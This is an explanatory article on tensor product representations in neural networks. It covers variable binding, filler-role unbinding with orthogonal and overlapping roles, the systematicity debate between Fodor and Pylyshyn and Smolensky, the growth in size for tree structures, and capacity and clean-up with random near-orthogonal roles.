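# Tensor product representations in neural networks: variable binding, orthogonal roles and generalisation

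## The variable-binding problem

A tensor product representation stores structured information, such as a sentence or a visual scene, in a single array of numbers. It belongs to the theory of neural networks, systems in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along adjustable connections. It grew out of a dispute in the 1980s over whether such networks could be models of thought. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out the full scheme in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He offered it as an answer to the variable-binding problem, which is how a network that holds only numbers can represent what goes with what. If a network registers only cats, dogs and chasing from the sentence "cats chase dogs", it loses the information about which animals are doing the chasing.

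### Vectors and dot products

Each unit in a network has a numerical activity level. The activity levels of a group of units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector that represents the network's current input. Smolensky illustrates this with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English and had one output unit for each phonetic feature. For the vowel in "we", the units for front, tensed and high-frequency had activity 1 and those for back, stop and nasal had activity 0, so the vector over these six units is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). This representation is distributed, because many units help represent each sound and each unit helps represent many sounds. A local representation instead uses one unit for each thing represented.

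The dot product measures how far two vectors overlap. It is calculated by multiplying the first number of one by the first number of the other, the second by the second, and so on, then adding up the products. A large positive result means the vectors point in similar directions, and zero means they are orthogonal, with no overlap. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which *dogs* is the vector (2.0, −0.3) and *jump* is (0.6, 1.8). Their dot product is 1.2 − 0.54 = 0.66, while the dot product of *dogs* with itself is 4.09.

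Adding the *dogs* and *jump* vectors gives (2.6, 1.5), which represents "dogs jump". The dot product of this sum with the *dogs* vector tests whether *dogs* is present. It equals 4.75, of which 4.09 comes from *dogs* itself and 0.66 from *jump*. The contribution from *jump* is called interference. It would be zero if the two vectors were orthogonal, which is the most obvious advantage of orthogonal codes.

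### What addition loses

Much current work on the internals of trained networks assumes that they do something like adding up concept vectors, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. But as McCoy and colleagues point out, addition ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become *cats* + *chase* + *dogs*. Addition also fails to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

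The same problem arises with scenes. If four units represent red, blue, square and circle, a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), have the same sum. The four feature vectors are orthogonal, so each feature can be read off without interference, but the sum does not show which colour belongs to which shape. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) illustrate this with a red apple and a green pear in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. The problem is known as the superposition catastrophe, and discussion of it goes back at least to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

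In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost when a description lists the colours and shapes in a scene without pairing them. Each of their images contained 18 coloured shapes, drawn from six colours and six shapes. Knowing exactly which colours and which shapes appear still leaves about eight billion possible scenes, or 32.9 bits of uncertainty out of 39.9 for the scene as a whole.

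Huang and colleagues then examined DINOv2-Large, an image network that has one vector for each patch of the picture and another that summarises the whole picture. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, trained to report one fact about the input. Linear readouts of the summary vector recovered less than 1% of the binding information that the features alone did not determine. Readouts that could also multiply the vector's numbers together recovered 38%. Of all the information about which objects are present, including their features, the best readout of the summary vector recovered 48.5%, compared with 92.2% from the full set of patch vectors. These figures measure what an outside decoder can extract, and Huang and colleagues warn that the network itself may not use this information. The gain from multiplying is still suggestive, because a tensor product also binds by multiplication.

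### Fillers and roles

Any solution has to record where each element occurs as well as which elements are present. An element of a structure is usually called a *filler*, and the position it occupies is called a *role*. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, and the roles are subject, verb and object. In the fraction 3/7, the fillers are 3 and 7, and the roles are numerator and denominator. Binding joins a filler to its role. Smolensky also calls fillers values and roles variables, which gives the problem its name.

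Smolensky breaks the string *aba* into pairs of symbol and position, with *a* in first position, *b* in second and *a* in third. The string can be rebuilt from these pairs in any order, so addition can still be used to combine the parts of a string, provided that each part is a pair.

The theorist chooses the roles, and a bad choice loses information. Suppose a letter's role is its pair of neighbours instead of its position. Then *aaa* and *aaaa* yield the same set of letter-role pairs (an *a* at the left edge, an *a* between two others, and an *a* at the right edge), so no later computation on that set can distinguish the two strings.

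### Two simple escapes

The simplest remedy is a *conjunctive code*, which gives every filler-role pair its own vector, unrelated to all the others, so cats-as-subject has one vector and cats-as-object has another. A *compositional code* uses the same vector for a feature wherever the feature occurs. The plain sum described above was compositional and still failed, so reusing vectors is not enough on its own to bind fillers to roles.

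A conjunctive code does distinguish the two sentences, but its first drawback is size. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering*, observe that the number of vectors grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With four attributes of ten values each, a compositional code needs 40 vectors and a conjunctive one needs 10,000. They add that reusing features helps with new objects. A system with separate features for shape and position can represent where a circle is the first time it encounters one, because it already has the position features.

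The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had pressed both complaints much harder in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They consider a network that represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by switching on the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The same features also represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but the number of basic features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. John-agent is also no more related to John-patient than to "has a handle", even though the first two labels both contain "John".

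The other way to avoid the problem is to keep fillers in separate slots. NETtalk, for example, took in seven letters at a time and gave each its own pool of units. Smolensky calls such pools registers, and objects that they confine each variable to one region of the network, so the values get the benefits of distributed representation but the variables do not.

Greff and colleagues also describe practical difficulties in their 2020 survey. If each slot is tied to a place in the image, an object that moves may change slots, and the network can lose track of its identity. If each slot is tied to a category, the network cannot represent two objects of the same category. If the slots are interchangeable, there must be some way to assign objects to them.

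Placing *dogs* in the first of two slots gives the vector (2.0, −0.3, 0, 0), and placing it in the second gives (0, 0, 2.0, −0.3). The dot product of these vectors is zero, so dogs-as-subject and dogs-as-object overlap no more than they would in a conjunctive code, even though both vectors contain the same two numbers. A network can exploit this resemblance only if it processes every slot with the same connection weights or learns some equivalent. Slots are a limiting case of the tensor product representation, in which each role vector consists of a single 1 among zeros.

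### The systematicity challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about conjunctive features was one step in an attack on connectionism, as people then called the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They ask the reader to imagine learning a language from an enormous phrase book. It would be possible to learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody's command of a native language has gaps like that, and they hold that thought has none either. The argument runs:

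1. Thought is systematic. Anyone able to think that John loves the girl is able to think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two mental representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part makes roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it occurs.
3. Connectionist representations have no such parts. They have active units and causal links between units, and "sends activation to" is not the same relation as "is a constituent of".
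4. Therefore the mind, at the level of its representations, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a network might *implement* a symbol system, much as transistors do. *Systematicity redux* describes the result as a dilemma for connectionists. Either they cannot explain systematicity, and their theory of the mind is inadequate, or they explain it by building a symbol system out of units, and they have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

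The first premise is hard to reject outright, but it is vaguer than it looks. In *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) complain that nobody had established how systematic people are, so nobody could check whether a symbolic architecture predicts the right amount of systematicity. The second premise is an inference to the best explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn support it partly with the remark that "there don't seem to be any others on offer", so it weakens as soon as somebody offers another explanation. Smolensky, whose work on tensor products began as a reply to them, challenged the third. He wanted ordinary connectionist processing to operate on vectors with real constituent structure, because he thought a network that merely implemented a symbol system would be just as brittle as the symbol system itself.

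The second premise also does not fully explain what it is meant to explain. Shared parts allow a system to treat "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" alike, but do not ensure that it does. A symbol system could have correct syntax and still contain a rule that applies only when John is the subject.

### Three degrees of novelty

The natural way to test systematicity in a network that learns from examples is to measure its performance on examples that were not in its training set. These examples can be new in different ways. Suppose the training set consists of "cats chase dogs" and "birds watch cats".

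- "Birds chase cats" is a *new combination*. Each word has already appeared in its present role, only not in this company.
- "Dogs watch cats" contains a *new binding*. The network has met *dogs*, and it has met subjects, but never *dogs* as a subject.
- "Zorks chase cats" contains a *new element*, a word that appeared nowhere in training.

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, showed why the distinction matters. St. John and McClelland had trained a network on 1,750 of the 2,000 sentences in a miniature language, and it interpreted 97% of the remaining 250 correctly. The language had ten nouns and ten verbs, so a given word filled a given position in 200 sentences. A word would be missing from a position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held back, which is extremely unlikely under random selection. The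 network was therefore almost certainly tested on new combinations of words it had already seen in those positions.

People can use a new word in a position where they have never heard it. In Hadley's example, a child at the zoo asks what an otter is, is told "this is an otter", and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one, using the word as a subject for the first time.

New symbols raise a further difficulty. Niklasson and van Gelder trained a network to transform logical formulas, using 126 formulas without the symbol *s*, and then tested it on 162 that contained *s*. It got every one right in each of five training runs, but this success depended on how the vector for *s* was produced. A separate network had generated the vectors for all the symbols from their place in a hierarchy of classes, so the vector for *s* reflected that it was a proposition, like *p*, *q* and *r*. Niklasson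 and van Gelder say that a network could not be expected to cope with a symbol whose vector was utterly unlike anything familiar, any more than a person can use "zork" properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. Some overlap between the vectors seems to have helped the network handle *s*.

### Representation and generalisation

Papers on this topic often make two claims together that need separate evidence. The first is that a network has a compositional representation, in which the same vectors recur for the same parts. The second is that the network generalises compositionally, which means it behaves correctly on new arrangements of known parts. Hadley makes much the same distinction, using "compositionality" only for the structure of representations and "systematicity" for the behaviour that results from it.

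How a network encodes bindings can be a misleading guide to how well it generalises, and the reverse is also true. A network may encode every binding in a reusable form but fail on new ones because its later stages have learned to respond only to the bindings seen in training. A network with a purely conjunctive code, which gives each role-filler pair its own vector, can do well on a test of new combinations if every pair in the test appeared in training. Greff and colleagues take the failures of neural networks to reuse knowledge as a sign that they lack compositional representations. They may be right, but a network with compositional representations could fail in the same way if its later stages didn't make use of them.

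Orthogonal roles may affect storage and generalisation in opposite ways. If the vectors for subject and object are orthogonal, the fillers of the two roles do not interfere, and a network can store "cats chase dogs" and recover each word exactly. But dogs-as-subject and dogs-as-object then have a dot product of zero, as they do with slots, so training a linear readout on one does not change its response to the other. Overlapping roles would let some learning transfer between them, but would also cause some interference. It is therefore unclear whether orthogonal roles improve generalisation or only storage.

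## How a tensor product binds fillers to roles

A tensor product representation stores a structure by splitting it into filler-role pairs, binding each pair by multiplication and adding up the results. The algebra of this storage is simple enough to work out exactly by hand. A further step, unbinding, recovers the filler of any given role. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) gave a short first account of the method, and his 1990 paper supplied the definitions and proofs.

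### From a sentence to a matrix

If we leave out the verb for now, "cats chase dogs" decomposes into two filler/role pairs, cats/subject and dogs/object. We represent *cats* as the vector (1, 2) and *dogs* as (3, −1), numbers chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1).

Binding uses the outer product, written ⊗, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and lays out the products in a grid. The grid has a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. With each inner bracket standing for a row, the two bindings are:

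cats ⊗ subject = (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) = [[1, 0], [2, 0]]

dogs ⊗ object = (3, −1) ⊗ (0, 1) = [[0, 3], [0, −1]]

Adding them cell by cell gives the tensor product representation of the sentence:

[[1, 3], [2, −1]]

In general, a structure with fillers f₁, f₂, … in roles r₁, r₂, … has the representation f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …. The reversed sentence, "dogs chase cats", has the matrix [[3, 1], [−1, 2]], which differs from the original sentence's matrix. Adding the plain word vectors instead gives (4, 1) for both sentences.

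Taking the dot product of each row with the subject role shows which word is the subject. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), exactly the vector for *cats*. The same calculation with the object role gives (3, −1).

A tensor product treats fillers and roles alike, so a filler can also retrieve its role. The vector (1/7, 3/7) has a dot product of 1 with *cats* and 0 with *dogs*. Adding 1/7 of the first row to 3/7 of the second gives (1, 0), the subject role. Smolensky points out that retrieving roles is less straightforward in practice, because a role usually has one filler but a filler may have several roles. For "cats chase cats", the same calculation gives (1, 1), the sum of the two roles.

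Each cell of the matrix has a meaning if the numbers in the vectors do. Suppose the first number of a filler measures how furry the thing is, and the second number of a role measures how much its filler is acted upon. The top right cell then represents something furry being acted upon. A tensor product is therefore conjunctive at the level of features, since each cell combines one feature of the filler with one feature of the role. It is also compositional, because every binding that involves dogs uses the same vector for *dogs*.

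A network can bind and unbind using connections that multiply. Smolensky's design has a bank of filler units, a bank of role units and one binding unit for each pairing of the two. A junction multiplies the activities of a filler unit and a role unit and passes the product to their binding unit. For unbinding, the junctions take activity from the role and binding units and pass the products to the filler units. One set of filler and role units can make only one binding at a time, but the binding units keep the earlier ones. Smolensky thought human vision worked similarly. People maintain a huge number of bindings between properties and locations, but in any period of about 50 milliseconds they establish new ones only for a small region of the visual field.

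The tensor product uses the same arithmetic as Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units in proportion to the product of their activities. If the cells of the matrix are connection strengths instead of activities, the matrix is a small associative memory that produces a filler when given a role. Like other associative memories, it mixes up its contents when the cues, here the roles, are similar.

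### When roles overlap

The subject and object roles above are orthogonal. Now change the object role to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but has a dot product of 0.6 with the subject role. Dogs-as-object becomes [[1.8, 2.4], [−0.6, −0.8]], and the sentence becomes:

[[2.8, 2.4], [1.4, −0.8]]

Multiplying this by the subject role gives (2.8, 1.4), which is the vector for *cats*, (1, 2), plus 0.6 times the vector for *dogs*, (3, −1).

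Smolensky calls this procedure self-addressing unbinding, because each role vector is used to retrieve its own filler, and he calls the unwanted share the intrusion of one role into another. The intrusion of role j into role i is (rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ), which equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors multiplied by the ratio of rⱼ's length to rᵢ's. Doubling the object role to (1.2, 1.6) would therefore raise the intrusion to 1.2, and a query for the subject would return more of *dogs* than of *cats*.

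The harm from an intrusion depends on the next step. If a network with a fixed vocabulary replaces (2.8, 1.4) with the nearest word vector, it still gets *cats*, at a distance of 1.9 compared with 2.4 for *dogs*. But if it picks the word with the largest dot product, it gets *dogs*, by 7.0 to 5.6, because the *dogs* vector is longer.

A filler can still be recovered exactly when roles overlap, by multiplying the matrix by a vector other than the role itself. To recover the subject, this vector must have a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The first condition makes its first number 1. The second requires 0.6 + 0.8y = 0, where y is its second number, so y = −0.75. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −0.75) gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 from the first row and 1.4 + 0.6 = 2 from the second. The result is the vector for *cats*, with no contribution from *dogs*.

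Smolensky proved that such an unbinding vector exists for every role if the roles are linearly independent and each has only one filler. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes how to find the unbinding vectors for any set of linearly independent vectors by inverting the matrix whose columns are those vectors and taking the rows of the inverse. The paper uses this method to unbind by filler, but the calculation is the same for roles. Exact storage therefore requires linear independence, a much weaker condition than orthogonality.

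### What orthogonality adds

The calculation above assumed that the numbers in the matrix were exact. Suppose instead that each has a small, independent random error of typical size σ. After unbinding, the typical error in each recovered number is σ times the length of the unbinding vector. The vector (1, −0.75) has length √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25, so the errors are 25% larger than they would be with orthogonal roles.

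For two roles of length 1, the length of the unbinding vector is one divided by the sine of the angle between them. A dot product of 0.6 between the roles gives a length of 1.25, 0.9 gives 2.3 and 0.99 gives 7.1. Two roles with a dot product of 0.99 are linearly independent, so the theorem still guarantees exact recovery, but a little noise in the matrix would cause a large error in the recovered filler. The length is never less than 1, because the unbinding vector must have a dot product of 1 with a role of length 1. It equals 1 only when the role is orthogonal to all the others, and then the role and its unbinding vector are the same.

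Using the role itself as the unbinding vector avoids the amplification but does not remove the intrusion. One compromise between this and exact unbinding is a regularised inverse, which keeps the unbinding vectors short by adding a small constant during the inversion. Zhang and McCoy (2026) use this method in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, with a constant of 0.1. They estimate their role vectors by training, so these are slightly wrong. In the example, the same method gives the unbinding vector (0.87, −0.56), which recovers 0.87 of *cats* plus 0.07 of *dogs*.

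| Object role | Key used for the subject | Result (*cats* is (1, 2)) | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | the role, (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | the role, (1, 0) | (2.8, 1.4) | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | exact, (1, −0.75) | (1, 2) | 1.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | regularised, (0.87, −0.56) | (1.08, 1.67) | 1.04 |

Orthogonal roles are useful for storage because the network needs no separate set of keys, and reading out a filler doesn't amplify noise.

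### Running out of room

Putting the verb back requires a third role. The subject and object keep the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the verb gets (0.6, 0.8). Because the verb role is 0.6 times the subject role plus 0.8 times the object role, binding *chase* to it has the same effect as adding 0.6 times *chase* to the subject and 0.8 times *chase* to the object. If *chase* is (5, 0), the sum is [[4, 7], [2, −1]]. A verbless sentence with the subject (4, 2) and the object (7, −1) has the same matrix, so no calculation on the matrix alone can distinguish the two. An unbinding vector for the verb would need a dot product of zero with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only (0, 0) meets that condition.

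For n roles to be linearly independent, their vectors need at least n dimensions, so three two-dimensional vectors can never be independent. Zhang and McCoy therefore choose role vectors with more dimensions than there are roles. A network with more roles than dimensions can still function if its fillers come from a short list, because most of the alternatives it could confuse never arise. Smolensky considers it an advantage that a tensor product degrades gradually as the structure grows, whereas separate slots hold everything perfectly until they are full and then can hold nothing more.

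Extra dimensions do not help when one matrix holds two structures at once. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" plus the matrix for "birds chase mice" equals the matrix for "cats chase mice" plus the matrix for "birds chase dogs". Every role now has two fillers, so the superposition catastrophe returns, between sentences instead of between words. Smolensky noticed the problem with pairs of letters, where *ab* plus *cd* equals *ad* plus *cb*. Binding each letter to its right-hand neighbour instead of its position removes the ambiguity, because *a*-before-*b* and *c*-before-*d* are different bindings from *a*-before-*d* and *c*-before-*b*.

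Smolensky, Lee and colleagues apply the same idea to whole facts. They multiply a predicate by all its arguments, as in chase ⊗ cats ⊗ dogs, and then add the facts together. Multiplying the total by the vectors for *chase* and *cats* leaves *dogs*. They used this to answer questions about short stories, such as where an apple was before it was in the kitchen. Each fact in those stories has a predicate and three arguments ("the apple is at the office at time 2"), so if each symbol's vector has d numbers, the total has d⁴, or 160,000 when d is 20.

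Even when all the fillers and all the roles are orthogonal, the representations of whole structures can still be linearly dependent. Smolensky's example is the set of two-letter strings *ax*, *bx*, *ay* and *by*, with each letter bound to its position. Their matrices satisfy *ax* − *bx* − *ay* + *by* = 0, because each binding is added once and subtracted once. Once a memory that responds linearly to these matrices has learned its responses to three of the strings, its response to the fourth is fixed, even if the task requires a different one.

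### Local and distributed versions

With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the matrix [[1, 3], [2, −1]] is *cats* and the second is *dogs*. Each column is a register, and Smolensky calls this case semi-local because only the fillers are distributed. If each filler also consists of a single 1 among zeros, the code is purely local and has one unit for each possible binding. McClelland and Rumelhart's model of how people recognise letters in four-letter words used both kinds of code. At one level it had a unit for each letter in each position, so 26 letters in four positions required 104 units, with only four active at a time. At a lower level, each position had its own group of units for line segments, and a letter was a pattern over that group.

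In a fully distributed tensor product, fillers and roles are both patterns over several units. In one of Smolensky's examples, from speech, the fillers are levels of sound energy, represented as peaks over four units, and the roles are moments in time, represented as peaks over five. Binding an energy level to a moment produces a two-dimensional peak on a grid of 20 units. Because the peaks are broad, neighbouring moments have similar vectors.

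Roles can be orthogonal without having separate units. Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (−0.8, 0.6), which have a dot product of zero. The sentence becomes:

[[−1.8, 2.6], [2, 1]]

Both words contribute to every cell, but multiplying the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) still returns exactly (1, 2). The matrix is a rotated version of the one with registers, and Smolensky observes that networks whose units only add up weighted inputs will, with a few qualifications, behave identically on both. Damage affects the two codes differently. Losing the first column erases *cats* and spares *dogs* in the register version, while it corrupts both words in the rotated one. A network can also learn different things from the two codes, and they can produce different behaviour in any network with nonlinear units, which includes practically all networks now in use.

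The similarity between two bindings, measured by their dot product, is the dot product of the fillers multiplied by the dot product of the roles. The dot product of *dogs* with itself is 10, so if the subject and object roles have a dot product of 0.6, the dot product of dogs-as-subject and dogs-as-object is 6. It would be zero if the roles were orthogonal.

In 1987 Smolensky presented this kind of overlap as a benefit, because a network could learn and exploit what similar roles have in common. But the dot product that makes this possible also appears in the formula for intrusion.

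### Trees and the cost of depth

In "birds know cats chase dogs", the object of *know* is itself a sentence. A tensor product can represent this nesting by using the matrix for the inner sentence as a filler. Multiplying each of the matrix's four numbers by both numbers in the outer object role gives a block of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers. Unbinding the outer role returns the inner matrix, and unbinding the inner subject role from that matrix returns *cats*. Equivalently, *cats* has a compound role, the subject of the object, whose vector is a tensor product of two simpler roles.

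The binding for the outer subject, *birds*, has only four numbers, so it cannot be added cell by cell to a block of eight. An implementation can keep a separate group of units for each depth or multiply the shallower bindings by a dummy role to make them the same size as the deeper ones.

Smolensky worked out the theory for binary trees, in which every branching point has a left and a right branch and the path from the top identifies each position. He showed that taking the left branch, taking the right branch and joining two trees into a larger one are all linear operations on the vectors. Taking the left branch moves every word in it up one level in a single multiplication, however many words there are. These operations describe how the pattern for a tree relates to the patterns for its parts. Smolensky didn't intend them as steps in a serial program, and a network can process the whole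 pattern at once.

Tensor product representations grow quickly as structures get deeper. If a word has F numbers and a role has R, a word at depth k takes F × Rᵏ numbers, so every extra level multiplies the total by R. Smolensky mentions the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units in his conclusion. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) assumed ten units for a word, enough to distinguish 1,024 words, and three for a role. He calculated that a tree with five levels would need (10 × 3)⁵ = 24,300,000 units, which he judged "not impossible but not terribly plausible either". Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) still cite this figure, as on the order of ten million, in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*. They conclude that the tensor product has the right algebra but requires too many units to be practical, and they promote a rival method of binding whose vectors stay the same size.

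Marcus's estimate looks far too high for the procedure he describes. His formula multiplies in another role and another ten-unit word at every level. But when a bound subtree becomes the filler of a new role, only the role is new. The word is multiplied in once, so the fifth level takes 10 × 3⁵ = 2,430 units, and separate groups for all five levels take 3,630 in total. His estimate would fit a scheme that multiplied in another word at each level, much as the story facts above are represented by multiplying their arguments together.

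The growth is still exponential, and it soon becomes a problem with more realistic vectors. If word vectors have 300 numbers and role vectors have ten, the fifth level needs 30 million numbers. An exact tensor product also needs at least as many units as slots do. A binary tree has 32 positions at the fifth level, so giving each one its own ten-unit slot takes 320 units. A tensor product with two independent role vectors of two numbers each also takes 320 (10 × 2⁵). Both methods reserve units for every position a tree might have, although most sentences use few of them. Marcus preferred what he called treelets, ready-made trees of registers that the mind fills in as needed, because their size grows only in proportion to the structure.

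The only ways to save space in a tensor product representation are to let roles overlap or to replace the tensor product with a binding operation that keeps vectors at a fixed size but introduces some error. Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata suggested in 1992 that the resulting loss of accuracy might correspond to people's difficulties with complex structures. Marcus replied that nobody had shown that the two matched.

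### Are the constituents really there?

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991; first published in 1990) argues that tensor products only seem to supply what Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionist networks lacked: parts that recur in different arrangements. In a classical symbol system, they say, a constituent is present whenever the whole is. For example, nobody can write "cats chase dogs" without writing "cats". When a network is in the state that represents the sentence, however, only the activity of its binding units exists. A theorist uses the vectors for *cats* and *dogs* to calculate that state, but the vectors are not themselves present. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the vectors cannot cause anything and so cannot explain why thought is systematic.

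The worked example illustrates the objection. With overlapping roles, the matrix for the sentence was [[2.8, 2.4], [1.4, −0.8]], and neither *cats* nor *dogs* appears in it as a row or column. The same matrix is also the sum of (2.8, 1.4) bound to (1, 0) and (2.4, −0.8) bound to (0, 1), and nothing in it favours one decomposition over the other. The objection does not apply to the register version, where the words appear as columns, but Fodor and McLaughlin could dismiss that version as a symbol system built out of units.

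Smolensky replied by distinguishing two levels of description. At the lower level a mental representation is a pattern of activity, and at the higher level it is a symbolic structure made up of filler-role bindings. The causal processes take place in the units and connections, and the symbolic description explains the regularities in those processes. Guarini develops this defence in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, arguing that it lets connectionists account for systematic representation without implementing a classical architecture. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* concedes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion survives Smolensky's counterexample.

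The algebra gives the reply some support. If the next layer of the network takes weighted sums of the binding units, its input is the contribution of cats-as-subject plus the contribution of dogs-as-object. Replacing *cats* with *birds* then changes that input by a fixed amount, whatever the object is. In that sense the constituent makes a definite difference to the next layer's input, even though no unit or group of units holds it. Nonlinear units further on can blur the separation, so how far it persists in a working network has to be tested by experiment. Zhang and McCoy are among those who have changed a language model's output by swapping one filler. Someone who holds that causing means making a difference will think this is enough. Fodor and McLaughlin require the constituent to be literally present, so no experiment of this kind could satisfy them.

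Their other complaint is harder to answer. They hold that an explanation of systematicity must show why a mind that can think one thought must, as a matter of law, be able to think its rearrangement, not just that a network could be set up that way. The definition of a tensor product doesn't require a network to have all the binding units, for example. Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense, which Smolensky analyses as a tensor product, left out many of them to save space. A network with the full set can represent both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", but whether it responds correctly to both depends on the connections that read the matrix, which most networks learn through training.

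## How many near-orthogonal roles fit in a vector

A vector with d numbers can hold at most d exactly orthogonal roles. A binary tree has 1,024 positions at its tenth level, and each needs its own role, so making them exactly orthogonal would take a vector with at least 1,024 numbers. Many more roles fit if they only need to be nearly orthogonal, but each one in use adds a little interference to the others. A system can therefore choose from far more roles than it can use at once.

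### Choosing from exponentially many roles

Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, the probability that their dot product exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of N vectors has fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is e^(dε²/4), the probabilities for all the pairs add up to less than 1. Some set of N vectors must therefore exist in which every pair has a dot product within ε of zero. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, N is about 22,000. Doubling d squares N, to about 485 million.

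The tolerance matters as much as the dimension. With d = 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, the same formula guarantees only 12 vectors, far fewer than the 1,000 that can be exactly orthogonal. The exponential bound exceeds d only when d is large compared with 1/ε².

### The error in reading one binding

The interference between random roles follows from a symmetry argument. Rotate the space so that one role is (1, 0, 0, …). Its dot product with another role is then the other role's first number. The squares of the other role's d numbers add up to 1 and no position is special, so the expected square of each number is 1/d. Haley and Smolensky (2020), in *Invertible Tree Embeddings using a Cryptographic Role Embedding Scheme*, prove the same result by integrating over the sphere. The typical dot product is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

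Suppose n random roles each hold a filler of length 1. Multiplying the sum of the bindings by one role returns its filler plus an error, which is the sum of the other fillers, each scaled by the small dot product of its role with the chosen role. The squared length of this error contains n − 1 squared dot products, each with an expected value of 1/d, and cross terms that average to zero because the dot products are as often negative as positive. The expected squared length is therefore (n − 1)/d. For 50 bindings and 1,000 dimensions it is 49/1,000 = 0.049, so the error is about 0.22 times as long as a filler.

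Those 50 roles could have been made exactly orthogonal, which would have eliminated the error. Random roles are worth the error when nobody knows in advance which 50 of a huge number of roles a structure will need.

Careful design can reduce the interference only up to a point. Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, cite the Welch bound, by which the average squared dot product between pairs of N unit vectors in d dimensions is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)) when N exceeds d. For 2,000 roles in 1,000 dimensions the bound is 0.0005, half the value for random roles. For 10,000 roles it is 0.0009, only about 10% below the random value.

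### Clean-up

A system with a fixed vocabulary can remove the remaining error by replacing the noisy result with the nearest known filler. This step, called clean-up, works well because the error usually spreads over many directions. If the fillers are random vectors of 100 numbers, an error of length 0.22 changes the dot product with any given wrong filler by only about 0.02, while the dot product with the correct filler is about 1.

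Haley and Smolensky tested the limits of clean-up using randomly drawn roles of 25, 100 or 200 numbers and fillers of 100 numbers, with vocabularies of 2,000 to 50,000 fillers. Clean-up generally chose the wrong filler less than 1% of the time when there were fewer than twice as many bindings as numbers in a role. At a ratio of two, the error is about 1.4 times as long as the filler itself, so the raw result is far from the right filler, but the right filler is still the nearest one.

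They found about the same ratio for news sentences, using a standard set of three million word vectors of 300 numbers each. With roles of only 25 numbers, a representation could hold a sentence of about 50 words. It has 300 × 25 = 7,500 numbers, half as many as 50 separate slots would need. Fewer numbers are enough because picking one word out of three million takes about 22 bits, far less information than 300 arbitrary numbers could carry.

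Repeated fillers make mistakes more likely because their errors no longer point in different directions. In Haley and Smolensky's worst case, one role holds *a* and all the others hold *b*, so every intrusion pushes the result towards *b*. They proved that the chance of reading *b* by mistake is below e^(−d/2n)/√(2πd/n). With half as many bindings as role dimensions, this bound is about 10%, although the errors they observed were well below it. Real sentences repeat words like "the" many times, so they fall between this case and random fillers.

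Clean-up can only return something already on the list, so it would replace a new word such as "zork" with a familiar one. Searching the list also takes time. In one widely used scheme, binding two vectors of N numbers takes on the order of N log N steps, but the original clean-up took N², according to *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025), which proposes a faster method.

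### Random roles for trees

Trees show why a large supply of roles is useful. In Haley and Smolensky's collection of parsed sentences, the deepest tree had 43 levels and one node had 98 children. Each tree filled few of the possible positions, but there were far too many positions to store a random role for each. Haley and Smolensky instead wrote the path to each node as a string of bits and passed it through a cryptographic hash function, which always gives the same random-looking bits for the same string. They computed a role vector from those bits whenever they needed one.

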